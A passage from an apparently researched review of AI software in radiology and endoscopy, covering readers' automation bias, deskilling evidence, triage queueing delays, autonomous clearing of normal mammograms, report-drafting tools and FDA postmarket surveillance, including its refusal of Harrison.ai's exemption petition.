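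Readers may also look in different places. Taib and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that, on cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often when using it (0.44 times per second, against 0.47 without it). This drop of about 6% is too small to explain by itself why sensitivity fell by almost half, so readers must also have interpreted what they saw differently.

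A more favourable eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with software. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the researchers call a more efficient search. The study included 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and reading time averaged about 30 seconds both with and without the software, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Concentrating on the marked areas is efficient if one of them contains the cancer, but it makes a cancer elsewhere easier to miss. Neither eye-tracking study tested what happens when readers are short of time.

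### Whether skill lasts

Clinicians who use software for years may become worse at finding what it misses, an effect known as deskilling. The main evidence in medical imaging comes from colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. Doctors then performed some colonoscopies with the software and some without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after.

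Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they started using the software and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a difference of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

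The two groups of patients differed, and Zhou warns that unmeasured differences could account for some of the decline. The second group had more men, who have more adenomas, but that should have raised detection slightly. It is also unclear whether every unaided examination in the second period was assigned at random. If doctors tended to use the software on patients who seemed more likely to have polyps, detection would have fallen among the rest without any loss of skill. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find.

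Three months also seems a short time for doctors with decades of practice to lose a skill. A change in attention is more plausible. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians less motivated and less focused. This decline might be easier to reverse, but it would weaken human review just as much while it lasted.

Doctors generally find more with the software switched on. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with software and 36.7% without it. However, Zhou's hospital, Stanford, found no improvement when it tried one such product in routine practice. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the tr

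ials would exaggerate the benefit if doctors' unaided performance had already declined in some of them, but they cannot test whether it had.

### Where assistance helps

Software that is right most of the time and finds things clinicians overlook can benefit patients even if clinicians catch few of its errors. MASAI may be an example, since radiologists using software found more cancers without more false alarms. Glinkowski and colleagues report that clinicians generally miss fewer fractures when they use software, with little loss of specificity, and that junior doctors in busy emergency departments benefit most. The clearest gains are for hips and limbs, and the results for ribs and spines are weaker.

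In lung screening, more of the software's errors seem to reach patients. Geppert and colleagues found that software raised readers' sensitivity for malignant nodules by 3 to 15 percentage points but lowered their specificity by 6 to 8 points. Per million people screened, they estimate that readers using software would find 150 to 750 more cancers and send 59,700 to 79,600 more healthy people for unnecessary follow-up scans. That is at least 80 such people for each additional cancer. All 11 studies they reviewed had a high risk of bias, so the figures are uncertain, but readers evidently did not reject enough of the software's false alarms to keep their specificity from falling.

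### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest proposal is for clinicians to form an opinion before they see the software's. The breast radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* explains that readers can then complete their usual search before the marks appear. But one group in Agarwal's experiment read every case without the software first, and the researchers found no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality. The instructions for the first mammography CADe product also told radiologists to finish their own reading first, and the product brought no reliable benefit in American clinics. Reading first preserves an independent opinion but does not ensure that the clinician combines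 that opinion correctly with the software's.

Dratsch has suggested showing how probable each output is, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). This could help readers tell a firm result from a guess. But the chest radiologists saw probabilities, and they did worse when these were in the middle of the range. In the prostate study, intermediate scores on a scale from 1 to 10 made readers' own ratings slightly more uncertain. Displaying uncertainty is therefore not enough unless readers also know how to use it.

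Training could teach clinicians to catch the software's errors, but brief training has not been enough. The radiologists in Agarwal's study read about the software's accuracy, saw 50 examples of its output and had to answer questions correctly before they began. They still gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. Twilt and colleagues, whose readers practised on six examinations, suggest that a longer training period might help. Telling readers after each case whether they or the software were right would address the problem more directly, but neither study tested this.

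Dratsch also proposes making users feel accountable for their decisions. The closest test is again the chest X-ray experiment, in which paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference. Professional responsibility for a real patient may be a stronger motive than a bonus. That possibility justifies testing accountability in practice, but it does not show that accountability works.

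The evidence is better for telling readers where an opinion came from. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the reported rate at which second readers corrected errors rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when they knew the first reader was software. These rates appear to be shares of all readings, not just the wrong ones, because second readers reversed 213 of 446 wrong first readings overall. Disclosure did not stop them from dismissing correct alarms. Of the 13 cancers they dismissed, seven were in cases where they knew the first reader was software.

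Taib and colleagues want makers to set thresholds that reduce missed cancers, because readers can dismiss some false alarms. They also want no increase in marks, which slow readers down. Changing the threshold cannot achieve both, so makers would need a more accurate algorithm.

Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing cases between radiologists and software instead of having both work on every one. They used radiologists' actual results for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, to calculate who should read each X-ray given the software's prediction. If a missed diagnosis would be very harmful, a radiologist should read about 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the prediction, and the software should decide the rest alone. However, the calculation considers only one abnormality at a time, and a patient whose X-ray is clearly free of airspace opacity may still have a broken rib.

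## Software that sorts worklists, clears normal scans or drafts reports

Some software already shares work with radiologists. Triage software influences which scan a radiologist opens first. Other software reports some scans as normal so that nobody opens them, and the newest products draft reports for a radiologist to sign. None of these products fits the labels "assistive" or "autonomous" well, and their makers have tested them in quite different ways.

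### Why triage software has needed no reader study

ContaCT, the first triage device the FDA authorised, analyses CT scans of the brain's arteries. If it finds signs of a blocked large artery, it alerts a stroke specialist by phone while a radiologist reads the scan as usual. Its maker, Viz.ai, did not run a reader study. The alert is the software's only diagnostic output, according to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology*. The specialist sees no mark or score, and must open the full images on a diagnostic screen before deciding on treatment.

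Viz.ai instead tested the software's accuracy on 300 archived scans from two American sites, about half of which showed a blockage. It then compared when the software sent alerts with when radiologists called specialists. Only 85 of the radiology reports recorded the time of the call, and 44 of those concerned blockages that the software had also found. In these cases, the radiologist called an average of 59 minutes after the scan, while the software sent its alert after an average of 7 minutes. The alert came first in 42 of the 44 cases.

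This comparison leaves out the blockages that the software missed, about one in eight, and it measures when the alert went out, not when anyone looked at the scan. The FDA accepted that the 44 cases might be unrepresentative but considered a 51-minute difference too large for that to explain, which seems right. The agency relied on published research as evidence of the benefit to patients, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment adds an average of 4.2 days of healthy life.

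Later studies have measured the effect in hospitals. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, cites a study in which software for the same type of stroke cut the time to notify the treatment team by 22 minutes and the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 23 minutes. The notification saving was less than half that in Viz.ai's test, but treatment also began sooner. In another study, the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19.

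The triage regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, made this kind of evidence the standard for later products. The FDA requires standalone accuracy, proof of effective triage, test protocols set in advance, and enough cases from important patient groups and scanner types.

These requirements are reasonable if an alert changes only when a radiologist reads a scan, but it may also change how they read it. A radiologist who knows that the software did not flag a scan may look at it less carefully. Neither an accuracy test nor a comparison of times would detect this form of automation bias.

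The American College of Radiology has suggested relying on standalone accuracy more widely. In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), a response to Harrison.ai's request to exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review, the college argued that reader studies may matter less if only clinicians qualified to read images unaided use the software. The FDA could then accept standalone accuracy in place of proof that CADe or CADx software improves reading. The argument depends on qualified readers handling the software's errors well, which they often failed to do in the experiments on chest X-rays and mammograms.

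### How an unflagged scan can lose time

When the FDA authorised ContaCT, it reasoned that a missed blockage carried "no risk compared to standard of care", because a radiologist would still read the scan as usual. This makes sense for ContaCT, which alerts a specialist without changing the order of the radiologist's queue. Other triage products move flagged scans to the front of the queue, so a scan the software missed waits longer than it would have without the software.

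Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, provide a way to calculate the delay. The researchers, who work at the FDA, averaged the reported accuracy of 82 cleared triage devices and got a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%. They modelled one radiologist who takes 10 minutes per scan on average and is busy 80% of the time. One scan in ten shows the urgent disease. Without the software, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, as many institutions still do according to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. The average wait is then

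reading time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) = 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 minutes.

With the software, flagged scans wait only for other flagged scans, because the model assumes that the radiologist interrupts any unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. Flagged scans take up 15.5% of the radiologist's time, so the same formula gives them an average wait of about 2 minutes. The radiologist still has the same amount of reading to do, and the average wait for all scans is still 40 minutes, so unflagged scans wait longer.

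| Scans (per 1,000) | Number | Average wait without software | Average wait with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target disease, flagged | 95 | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Target disease, missed | 5 | 40 minutes | 49 minutes |
| No target disease, flagged | 99 | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| No target disease, not flagged | 801 | 40 minutes | 49 minutes |

The average saving across all 100 patients with the disease is about 36 minutes, as Thompson and colleagues report. This is a good trade-off for the disease the software looks for, since 95 patients each wait 38 minutes less and five each wait nine minutes longer. The delay for unflagged scans grows with the workload. If the radiologist is busy 90% of the time, an unflagged scan waits 111 minutes instead of 90.

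The 801 patients in the last row do not have the disease that the software looks for, but some may have a different emergency. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), also from the FDA, simulated a radiologist who reads brain scans with two triage devices. One looks for blocked arteries and the other for subdural bleeding, which collects between the brain and the skull. Neither looks for subarachnoid bleeding, a dangerous kind of stroke. Patients with either targeted condition waited much less, but those with subarachnoid bleeding waited longer.

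With the paper's inputs, including 30 minutes per scan, and a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, the formula above gives an average wait of about 144 minutes for subarachnoid bleeding, instead of 120. A less specific subdural device would help these patients, because it would wrongly flag more of their scans. In a simulation with only the blocked-artery device, the delay for patients with subdural bleeding was under 15 minutes at the best threshold but grew to about 50 minutes as false alarms increased.

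Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that anyone assessing a triage device should count its effects on patients outside the target group. The FDA lists delay to other patients as a risk in its regulation, but relies on general testing and labelling to control it and does not specifically require makers to measure it. A maker could not measure the delay fully, because it depends on how busy a hospital is and which other triage devices it has bought. Nobody has yet checked the simulation of several devices against hospital records, although the earlier single-device model has passed such a check.

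### Scans that no radiologist reads

Sorting can also be useful when a few minutes' delay makes no difference. AuntMinnie's *CureMetrix wins FDA nod for mammo AI triage software* describes cmTriage, which sorts screening mammograms so that a clinic can send suspicious ones to its most senior radiologists, for example. Someone still has to read the mammograms at the bottom of the list, nearly all of which are normal. The obvious next step is to let the software report those without a radiologist.

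American radiologists opposed that step early on. After an FDA workshop in February 2020, at which some presenters had proposed ways to authorise autonomous software, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America sent the agency a joint letter of objection. Oakes (2020), in *Radiologists to FDA*, reported on it that July. According to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, the chairs of the two societies made several arguments:

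- Scanners and imaging protocols vary widely between hospitals, and published research suggests that algorithms often perform poorly on mixed populations.
- There was no defined way of making sure that an algorithm stayed accurate over time.
- Software that replaced a physician would also have to take account of context and notice secondary findings.

They wanted the FDA to wait until supervised products were in wider use and had a documented safety record.

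The societies represent people whose work such software would take over, but their arguments may still be right, and most can be tested. A developer can try its software at many hospitals and monitor it afterwards. Secondary findings are a harder problem, especially on chest X-rays, where a radiologist looking for pneumonia may notice a broken rib or a mass. The societies did support some autonomous software, suggesting that it could measure emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis on scans taken for other reasons and send the results to the patient's care team. This would add to a radiologist's reading without replacing it.

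European certification has gone further. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which reports some chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist and leaves the rest for radiologists to read. On 2 September 2026 Vara (2026) announced a class IIb certification for software that does the same with screening mammograms, which it called the first breast AI certified anywhere for this purpose.

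The certification covers organised screening but not women with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist reads every examination the software does not clear. Vara already had a certificate for its software to act as an independent second reader, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software* reported. National guidelines determine whether a programme may use the new function, and Vara does not expect any programme to adopt it immediately.

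### What sends a site back to full reading

Vara attributes the certification largely to its monitoring system, ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). For each site, the system sets the threshold below which the software clears a mammogram. It then tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, software faults, daily performance signals, and the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these signals moves outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every mammogram at that site.

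This directly addresses the societies' complaint about accuracy over time, but how well it does so depends on the limits. Neither Vara's press release nor Muff's longer post gives those limits or reports how often the system has detected a real fault.

Software faults can take a long time to show up in cancer detection rates. In PRAIM, the German study of Vara's software, the average site screened about 1,900 women a month. If such a site normally found 6 cancers per 1,000 women and a software fault caused a fifth of these to be missed, the rate would fall to 4.8. The site would find about nine cancers a month instead of 11, a difference well within the usual variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the site would need results from about 24,000 women, which would take about a year to collect.

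Technical signals, such as the share of mammograms the software clears, can reveal a change much sooner than later diagnoses can. If the software usually clears 60% of mammograms and a new X-ray machine pushes that to 75%, a day's worth of examinations would be enough to show that something had changed. But the share cleared would not show whether the software was missing cancers, and monitoring it would not detect a fault that left it unchanged. The most direct evidence of missed cancers comes from women who are diagnosed after the software cleared their mammograms, and that can take until the next screening two years later.

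Returning to full reading also requires enough radiologists, and Vara offers the function as a response to a shortage of them. A programme that had cut its reading capacity because software cleared most of its mammograms might struggle to restore it on the day the system raised an alarm.

### Vara's claims and the published evidence

Vara calls PRAIM an important part of the evidence for the certification. As The Next Web points out, radiologists in that study read every examination, so it does not show what happens to women whose mammograms no radiologist reads.

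PRAIM's data could still help answer that question. Researchers could count the cancers that radiologists found in examinations the software had labelled normal. That count would probably be too low, because radiologists may look less carefully after seeing a "normal" label. Researchers would also need to add the interval cancers.

A notified body did assess the product and may have seen evidence that Vara has not published, but Vara has not named the body, which makes this harder for outsiders to judge. The Next Web also found that Vara's figures for its share of the German screening programme range from about 50% to more than 60% across documents, and that Vara gives the size of PRAIM as 461,818 women, while the published paper has 463,094. These discrepancies do not affect patients' safety, but they are a reason to rely on the published paper over Vara's summary of it.

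### What a study of cleared mammograms has to show

Negative predictive value is a poor way to judge software that clears mammograms, because cancer is so rare in screening that the figure is always high. If 600 of 100,000 women screened have cancer, clearing 60% of the mammograms at random would miss about 360 cancers but still give a negative predictive value of 99.4%. Software that cleared the same number and missed only 1% of the cancers, or six, would raise it to just 99.99%.

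| | Cleared at random | Cleared by good software |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms cleared | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cancers among them | 360 | 6 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| Share of all cancers cleared | 60% | 1% |

Clearing scans at random would be unsafe, but it would still have a negative predictive value of 99.4% if 0.6% of the women screened had cancer. The useful figure is the share of cancers that the software clears as normal, and estimating it requires a large number of women with cancer.

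A study in which software clears none of 300 cancers would show with 95% confidence that it clears fewer than 1% of cancers. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of clearing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, finding 300 cancers means screening about 50,000 women. If the software misses one cancer, the study would need about 470 cancers, or nearly 80,000 women, to show the same thing. Software that clears 0.5% of cancers would have only a 22% chance of clearing none of 300, so a developer should plan for a larger study.

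A developer could collect 300 cancer cases from an archive much more cheaply. However, radiologists found most of the screening cancers in archives, and the software may do worse on those they overlooked. Testing on archived scans also can't measure how the software will perform on next year's equipment. Any design requires following the women whose scans were cleared until their next screening to learn which of them had cancer.

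*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a recent Norwegian study of 30,724 archived tomosynthesis examinations. If only examinations that the software rated high-risk had gone to a radiologist, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Many women's images would have had no human reader, because removing one of the two readers from every examination would cut reading by only 50%.

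If the Norwegian programme finds about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, 2.7% is about five women, and the true share could be as high as 6%. The 2.7% also leaves out interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed too.

A screening programme might still accept a loss of 2.7%. Pairs of radiologists missed about a quarter of cancers in the control group of the Swedish MASAI trial, and radiologists could give difficult mammograms the time they save on normal ones. The 1% limit in the example is therefore only an illustration. A fair comparison would weigh the cancers missed because nobody read the mammogram against any extra cancers radiologists found in the time they saved, and only a trial in a working programme can measure both.

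### Reports that software drafts

Software that drafts reports changes the radiologist's work but leaves a radiologist in charge of every scan. In June 2026 the Israeli company Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted a breakthrough designation to First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) links the product to growing delays in reading outpatient scans.

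Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its drafting software in November 2026. According to its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the software uses the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's clinical history. A radiologist then edits and approves the draft.

A breakthrough designation gives a device's maker more contact with FDA reviewers during development and priority once it applies for authorisation. The maker still has to show that the device is safe and effective before the FDA will authorise its sale. According to Harrison.ai's press release, the FDA has neither cleared nor approved the drafting software, and 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorisation. Some of the others are still in development.

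The same press release gives two early results. In a pilot reader study, radiologists took 49% less time to report with a draft than without one (confidence interval 43% to 54%). In an internal test covering 14 important findings, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

The second result resembles the early evidence for mammography CADe, which marked many overlooked cancers but brought no reliable gain in American clinics. A finding in a draft helps the patient only if the radiologist believes it. The 63% figure also does not measure how many false findings the drafts contained or how many real ones they left out. The time saving is hard to interpret because it may have come from less typing, which is harmless, or from less time looking at the images, which could be harmful.

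A study of drafting software should judge the signed report, because that is what the patient's doctor receives. The formula for missed cancers under human review also applies here. Suppose that 5% of drafts contain a serious error, and that radiologists leave 40% of those errors in place and introduce a serious error into 0.5% of sound drafts. About 2.5% of signed reports would then be seriously wrong. If radiologists working without drafts make serious errors in 3% of reports, the software helps. But if radiologists reviewing drafts leave 60% of the errors in place, the share of signed reports with serious errors rises to 3.5% and the software does harm, even though the drafts are no worse.

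A study needs to compare reports that radiologists write unaided, software drafts that radiologists have edited and signed, and the same drafts before editing. Comparing the last two shows which errors radiologists correct and which they add. Researchers should count omissions separately from false statements, because a reader can check a false statement against the image but has to notice an omission without any prompt. A written report does not rate how suspicious each finding is, so researchers cannot rely on the AUC and would have to measure sensitivity and specificity for each important finding.

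A study needs about 90 drafts with serious errors to estimate, within 10 percentage points, the share of those errors that radiologists leave uncorrected. If 5% of drafts have serious errors, that means collecting about 1,800 drafts. Researchers could insert errors to save time, but radiologists who find a mistake in every third draft will check more carefully than those who find one in 20. Radiologists may also check less carefully after months of accurate drafts or at the end of a long shift, so researchers should run at least part of the study during routine work. They should also record the time radiologists spend on the images separately from the time they spend on the text.

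## Surveillance after a device is on sale

The tests a maker runs before sale will usually miss a fault that affects one scan in 1,000, or that appears only with a scanner released the following year. The FDA has four main tools for finding or controlling such problems later: device reports, recalls, surveillance orders and change control plans. Device reports and recalls work only if somebody notices a problem.

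### Four instruments and their triggers

Makers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must file a medical device report with the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Makers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that reportable events can include user error as well as faults in the device. Makers usually have 30 days to report, or five if they must act to protect the public from substantial harm. Reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians.

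The FDA has long published these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In March 2026 it launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and that system was due to replace MAUDE in May. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the new system should give the public access to older device reports and better tools for sorting them, but the rules on what makers must report stay the same.

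A recall happens when a device on sale is found to be defective or to break the law. The maker usually starts the recall and either withdraws the device or corrects it where it is, which for software can mean an update.

Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a class II or III device after it goes on sale. It can do so if the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, if many children will probably use the device, if it will stay implanted for more than a year, or if it supports life outside a medical facility. Most imaging software could qualify only under the first condition.

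A maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing future updates and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new submission. Plans are voluntary, and the RSNA (2026) calls their use inconsistent. They apply to updates before release and do not by themselves show whether the version already in use has become less accurate.

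### The FDA's reasoning in January 2020

When the FDA moved CADe software to the 510(k) route, a commenter asked it to require data from clinical use where necessary, to compare with the results makers had submitted before clearance. The FDA declined because it had regulated these products for nearly 20 years without requiring such studies and had seen no sign that they were needed. It had received no device reports about them in ten years, and the only recall concerned a product that its maker had distributed without premarket approval. The agency added that it could still order surveillance under section 522.

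Part of this reasoning is circular, because nobody had required the studies that could have produced a signal. The only other evidence was the device reports, and zero is not a believable count of the cancers that CADe failed to mark during ten years of national use. That figure reflects what people report more than how well the software worked. By then, Fenton's and Lehman's teams had used linked medical records instead of device reports and found no reliable benefit in everyday practice.

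Fifteen months later the agency rejected a similar inference. In January 2021 its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), had proposed to exempt 84 types of device from 510(k) review because MAUDE held few or no reports about them. The list included AI software, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. The withdrawal notice, HHS and FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), gives several reasons why such counts are a poor guide:

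- People fail to report many events.
- A low count may mean only that few devices are in use.
- Reports give little or no information about effectiveness.
- A wrong reading can lead to a wrong clinical decision without ever appearing in the database.

The FDA Law Blog remarked that anyone who has offered the FDA a lack of adverse events as evidence of safety knows the argument is "not a winning one".

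The lack of reports mattered less in the FDA's 2020 decision, which kept premarket review and added special controls, than in the 2021 proposal, where it was the whole case for ending review. But the database had the same weaknesses both times. If a lack of reports cannot show that a device is safe enough to skip review, it is also poor evidence that the device needs no monitoring.

### Why a missed cancer rarely becomes a report

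Suppose a woman has a screening mammogram, the software marks nothing, and the radiologist reports it as normal. Eighteen months later she finds a lump, and a different hospital diagnoses cancer. For this to lead to a device report, someone would have to look up the old mammogram, learn that the first clinic used software, recover the software's output, which the clinic may not have kept, and conclude that the missing mark contributed to the delay.

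If a device misses a cancer, its maker could still reply that it had worked properly. Software with a sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten even when working properly, so a single miss is not obviously a malfunction. A fall in sensitivity to 80% would be a serious fault, but no one could detect it from an individual case.

The clinician's role makes a report even less likely. With assistive software, the radiologist makes the diagnosis and signs the radiology report, so a missed cancer looks like the radiologist's mistake. The American College of Radiology (2026) says that radiologists rarely consider a disagreement with the software important enough to stop work and report. Those disagreements are the errors that radiologists notice and correct, and there is no disagreement to report when the radiologist and the software both miss a cancer.

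The source of an error is clearer with autonomous software, because no clinician read the image. But the other obstacles remain, and by a patient's next retinal examination, nobody may be able to tell whether disease was already present at the previous one.

Diagnostic errors do reach the database when something exposes them. HeartFlow Analysis, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries, accounts for 101 of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied. In one 2019 case, a patient with a negative result later developed serious chest pain, which led to another scan. A missed breast cancer seldom causes symptoms that lead so directly to a review of the software's output.

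### What the reports and recalls contain

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports, from 2010 to 2023, to 823 AI devices cleared through 510(k). A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor account for 594 of the reports. None of the reports falls under the codes for CADe, CADx or CADe/x, and only two fall under the main code for triage software. None falls under the code for retinal screening software either, but the study covered only 510(k) devices and so left out the original IDx-DR.

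Many of the reports are too incomplete to investigate. None gives the location of the event, and 73% do not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Only two reports are classed as deaths, and both concern the glucose monitor, which was apparently unrelated to either death. An older paper, *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, found 215 reports about software-only products between 2015 and 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices.

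Recalls are more informative. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, and also searched MAUDE and the safety notices makers had issued in 18 European countries.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| All AI devices | 903 | 43 (4.8%) |
| Radiology | 692 | 30 (4.3%) |
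| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| Clinical performance study available | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No such study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| No problem in MAUDE or the European notices | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Neither public source listed a matching problem for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Anyone watching only those sources would have had no warning about them. The researchers matched records by maker and product name, so they may have missed some matches.

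The low recall rate for software-only devices could mean that they have fewer faults than hardware, or that people find fewer of them. The link between recalls and missing studies is also uncertain. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, devices with missing information had an estimated 39% higher rate of recall, but the credible interval runs from a rate 16% lower to one about three and a half times as high.

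Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined a similar group of 950 devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. According to MedTech Dive, they found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. They also found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Faults found this early may well have been present at launch, when better testing could have caught them. Slow declines in accuracy are harder to detect, so a low number of late recalls does not show that they are rare.

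### Harrison.ai's offer to trade review for monitoring

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian developer, asked the FDA to accept more monitoring after sale in exchange for less review before it. The company wanted a partial exemption from 510(k) for CADe, CADx, CADe/x and triage software. A maker with one clearance for a CADe, CADx or CADe/x product could have sold new products of any of those three types without submitting a 510(k), according to the FDA's notice of the petition (FDA, 2025). A maker with a triage clearance could have done so only for other triage products. The exemption would have covered device codes that make up about 15% of clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

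In return, makers would have had to accept new special controls:

- a postmarket plan that includes performance monitoring
- software results that a clinic can retrieve and export
- electronic instructions within the product itself
- sale only to sites that train their users, who must be qualified to interpret the images without the software

The existing special controls would have stayed in force, along with the duties to report adverse events and manage recalls.

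Harrison.ai mainly argued that American patients lack tools available elsewhere. Its chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings abroad but only five in the United States, according to RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), by two Massachusetts General Hospital physicians who disclose ties to the company. In its petition, the company blamed the 510(k) process for pushing makers towards narrow products, according to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. A radiologist looks for many abnormalities at once, so the complaint has some force. But a longer list of findings helps patients only if the software is accurate on each of them, and a maker's record with five findings is weak evidence that its software is accurate on the other 119.

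By law, the petition would have counted as granted if the FDA had not answered within 180 days. Becker's Hospital Review dates the submission to 22 October, which puts the deadline at about 20 April 2026.

Most of the public comments opposed the petition. The developer Lunit supported it, arguing that repeated 510(k)s add little safety when the maker is experienced, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Quibim, another developer, supported the petition on condition that it came with transparency and training requirements. The opponents included the RSNA, the Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging and the Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations. RevealDx, a developer that had just won a clearance, also objected, partly because nobody had shown that postmarket surveillance works for these products.

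The American College of Radiology listed changes it would want if the FDA granted the petition. It feared that a maker might get a simple product cleared just so that a harder one would qualify for the exemption. It therefore wanted the earlier clearance to involve the same device type, similar technology and a related kind of imaging, so that clearance for a chest X-ray product could not qualify a chest CT product for the exemption. It also wanted independent monitoring, public summaries of the results and more FDA audits.

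### Why the FDA refused

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Its first reason was that one clearance does not show that a company can develop its next product well. As evidence, it examined every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided software. According to Carey, the FDA had put all of them on hold at some point, each time partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of the makers already had an authorisation for similar software.

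Harrison.ai's reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, makes a weaker claim, that testing was a reason in most cases rather than all. The company argues, possibly correctly, that the FDA should examine its own expectations when every submission runs into trouble. All of these products were eventually cleared, so the figure does not show whether the holds led to better software or only to better paperwork. But it undermines the petition's assumption that experienced makers can be left to choose their own tests, since the FDA found their first attempts inadequate too.

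The second ground concerned whether radiologists would notice harmful changes in a device. When deciding whether to exempt a device, the FDA considers whether users would readily detect such a change before it hurt anyone or, failing that, whether the change would leave the risk much the same. Harrison.ai claimed that radiologists would detect these changes. The FDA disagreed because radiologists often do not know the true diagnosis when they read a scan. Gradual changes are even harder to notice than single errors, because a radiologist who sees a few cancers a month cannot tell by eye that the software has started to miss one in five instead of one in ten.

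The FDA also objected that makers would decide for themselves what their monitoring plans required. The petition gave the agency no way to evaluate individual plans. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the FDA argued that the exemption was against the public interest and that the law did not allow it.

Harrison.ai had also pointed to the small number of adverse events. The FDA replied that adverse event records do not include performance failures such as false positives, and that its own review may be one reason why reports and recalls are rare (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*). The agency had overlooked the first point in January 2020.

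The FDA suggested change control plans as another way to reach some of the petition's goals. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said the plans do not solve its main problem, the cost of the evidence needed for software that reports many findings. It proposed relying on standalone tests instead of reader studies because, it argued, clinicians "routinely verify" the software's output. The experiments on chest X-rays and mammograms give little support for that assumption.

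The available evidence justified the FDA's refusal to waive the 510(k) requirement, but the agency did not add any monitoring for the products it has already cleared.

### What active monitoring would need

Active monitoring means looking for errors without waiting for a complaint. It first requires linking each of the software's outputs to what later happened to the patient. A clinic would need to store the software's result and version number with the radiologist's report, then add any later diagnosis, including one made elsewhere.

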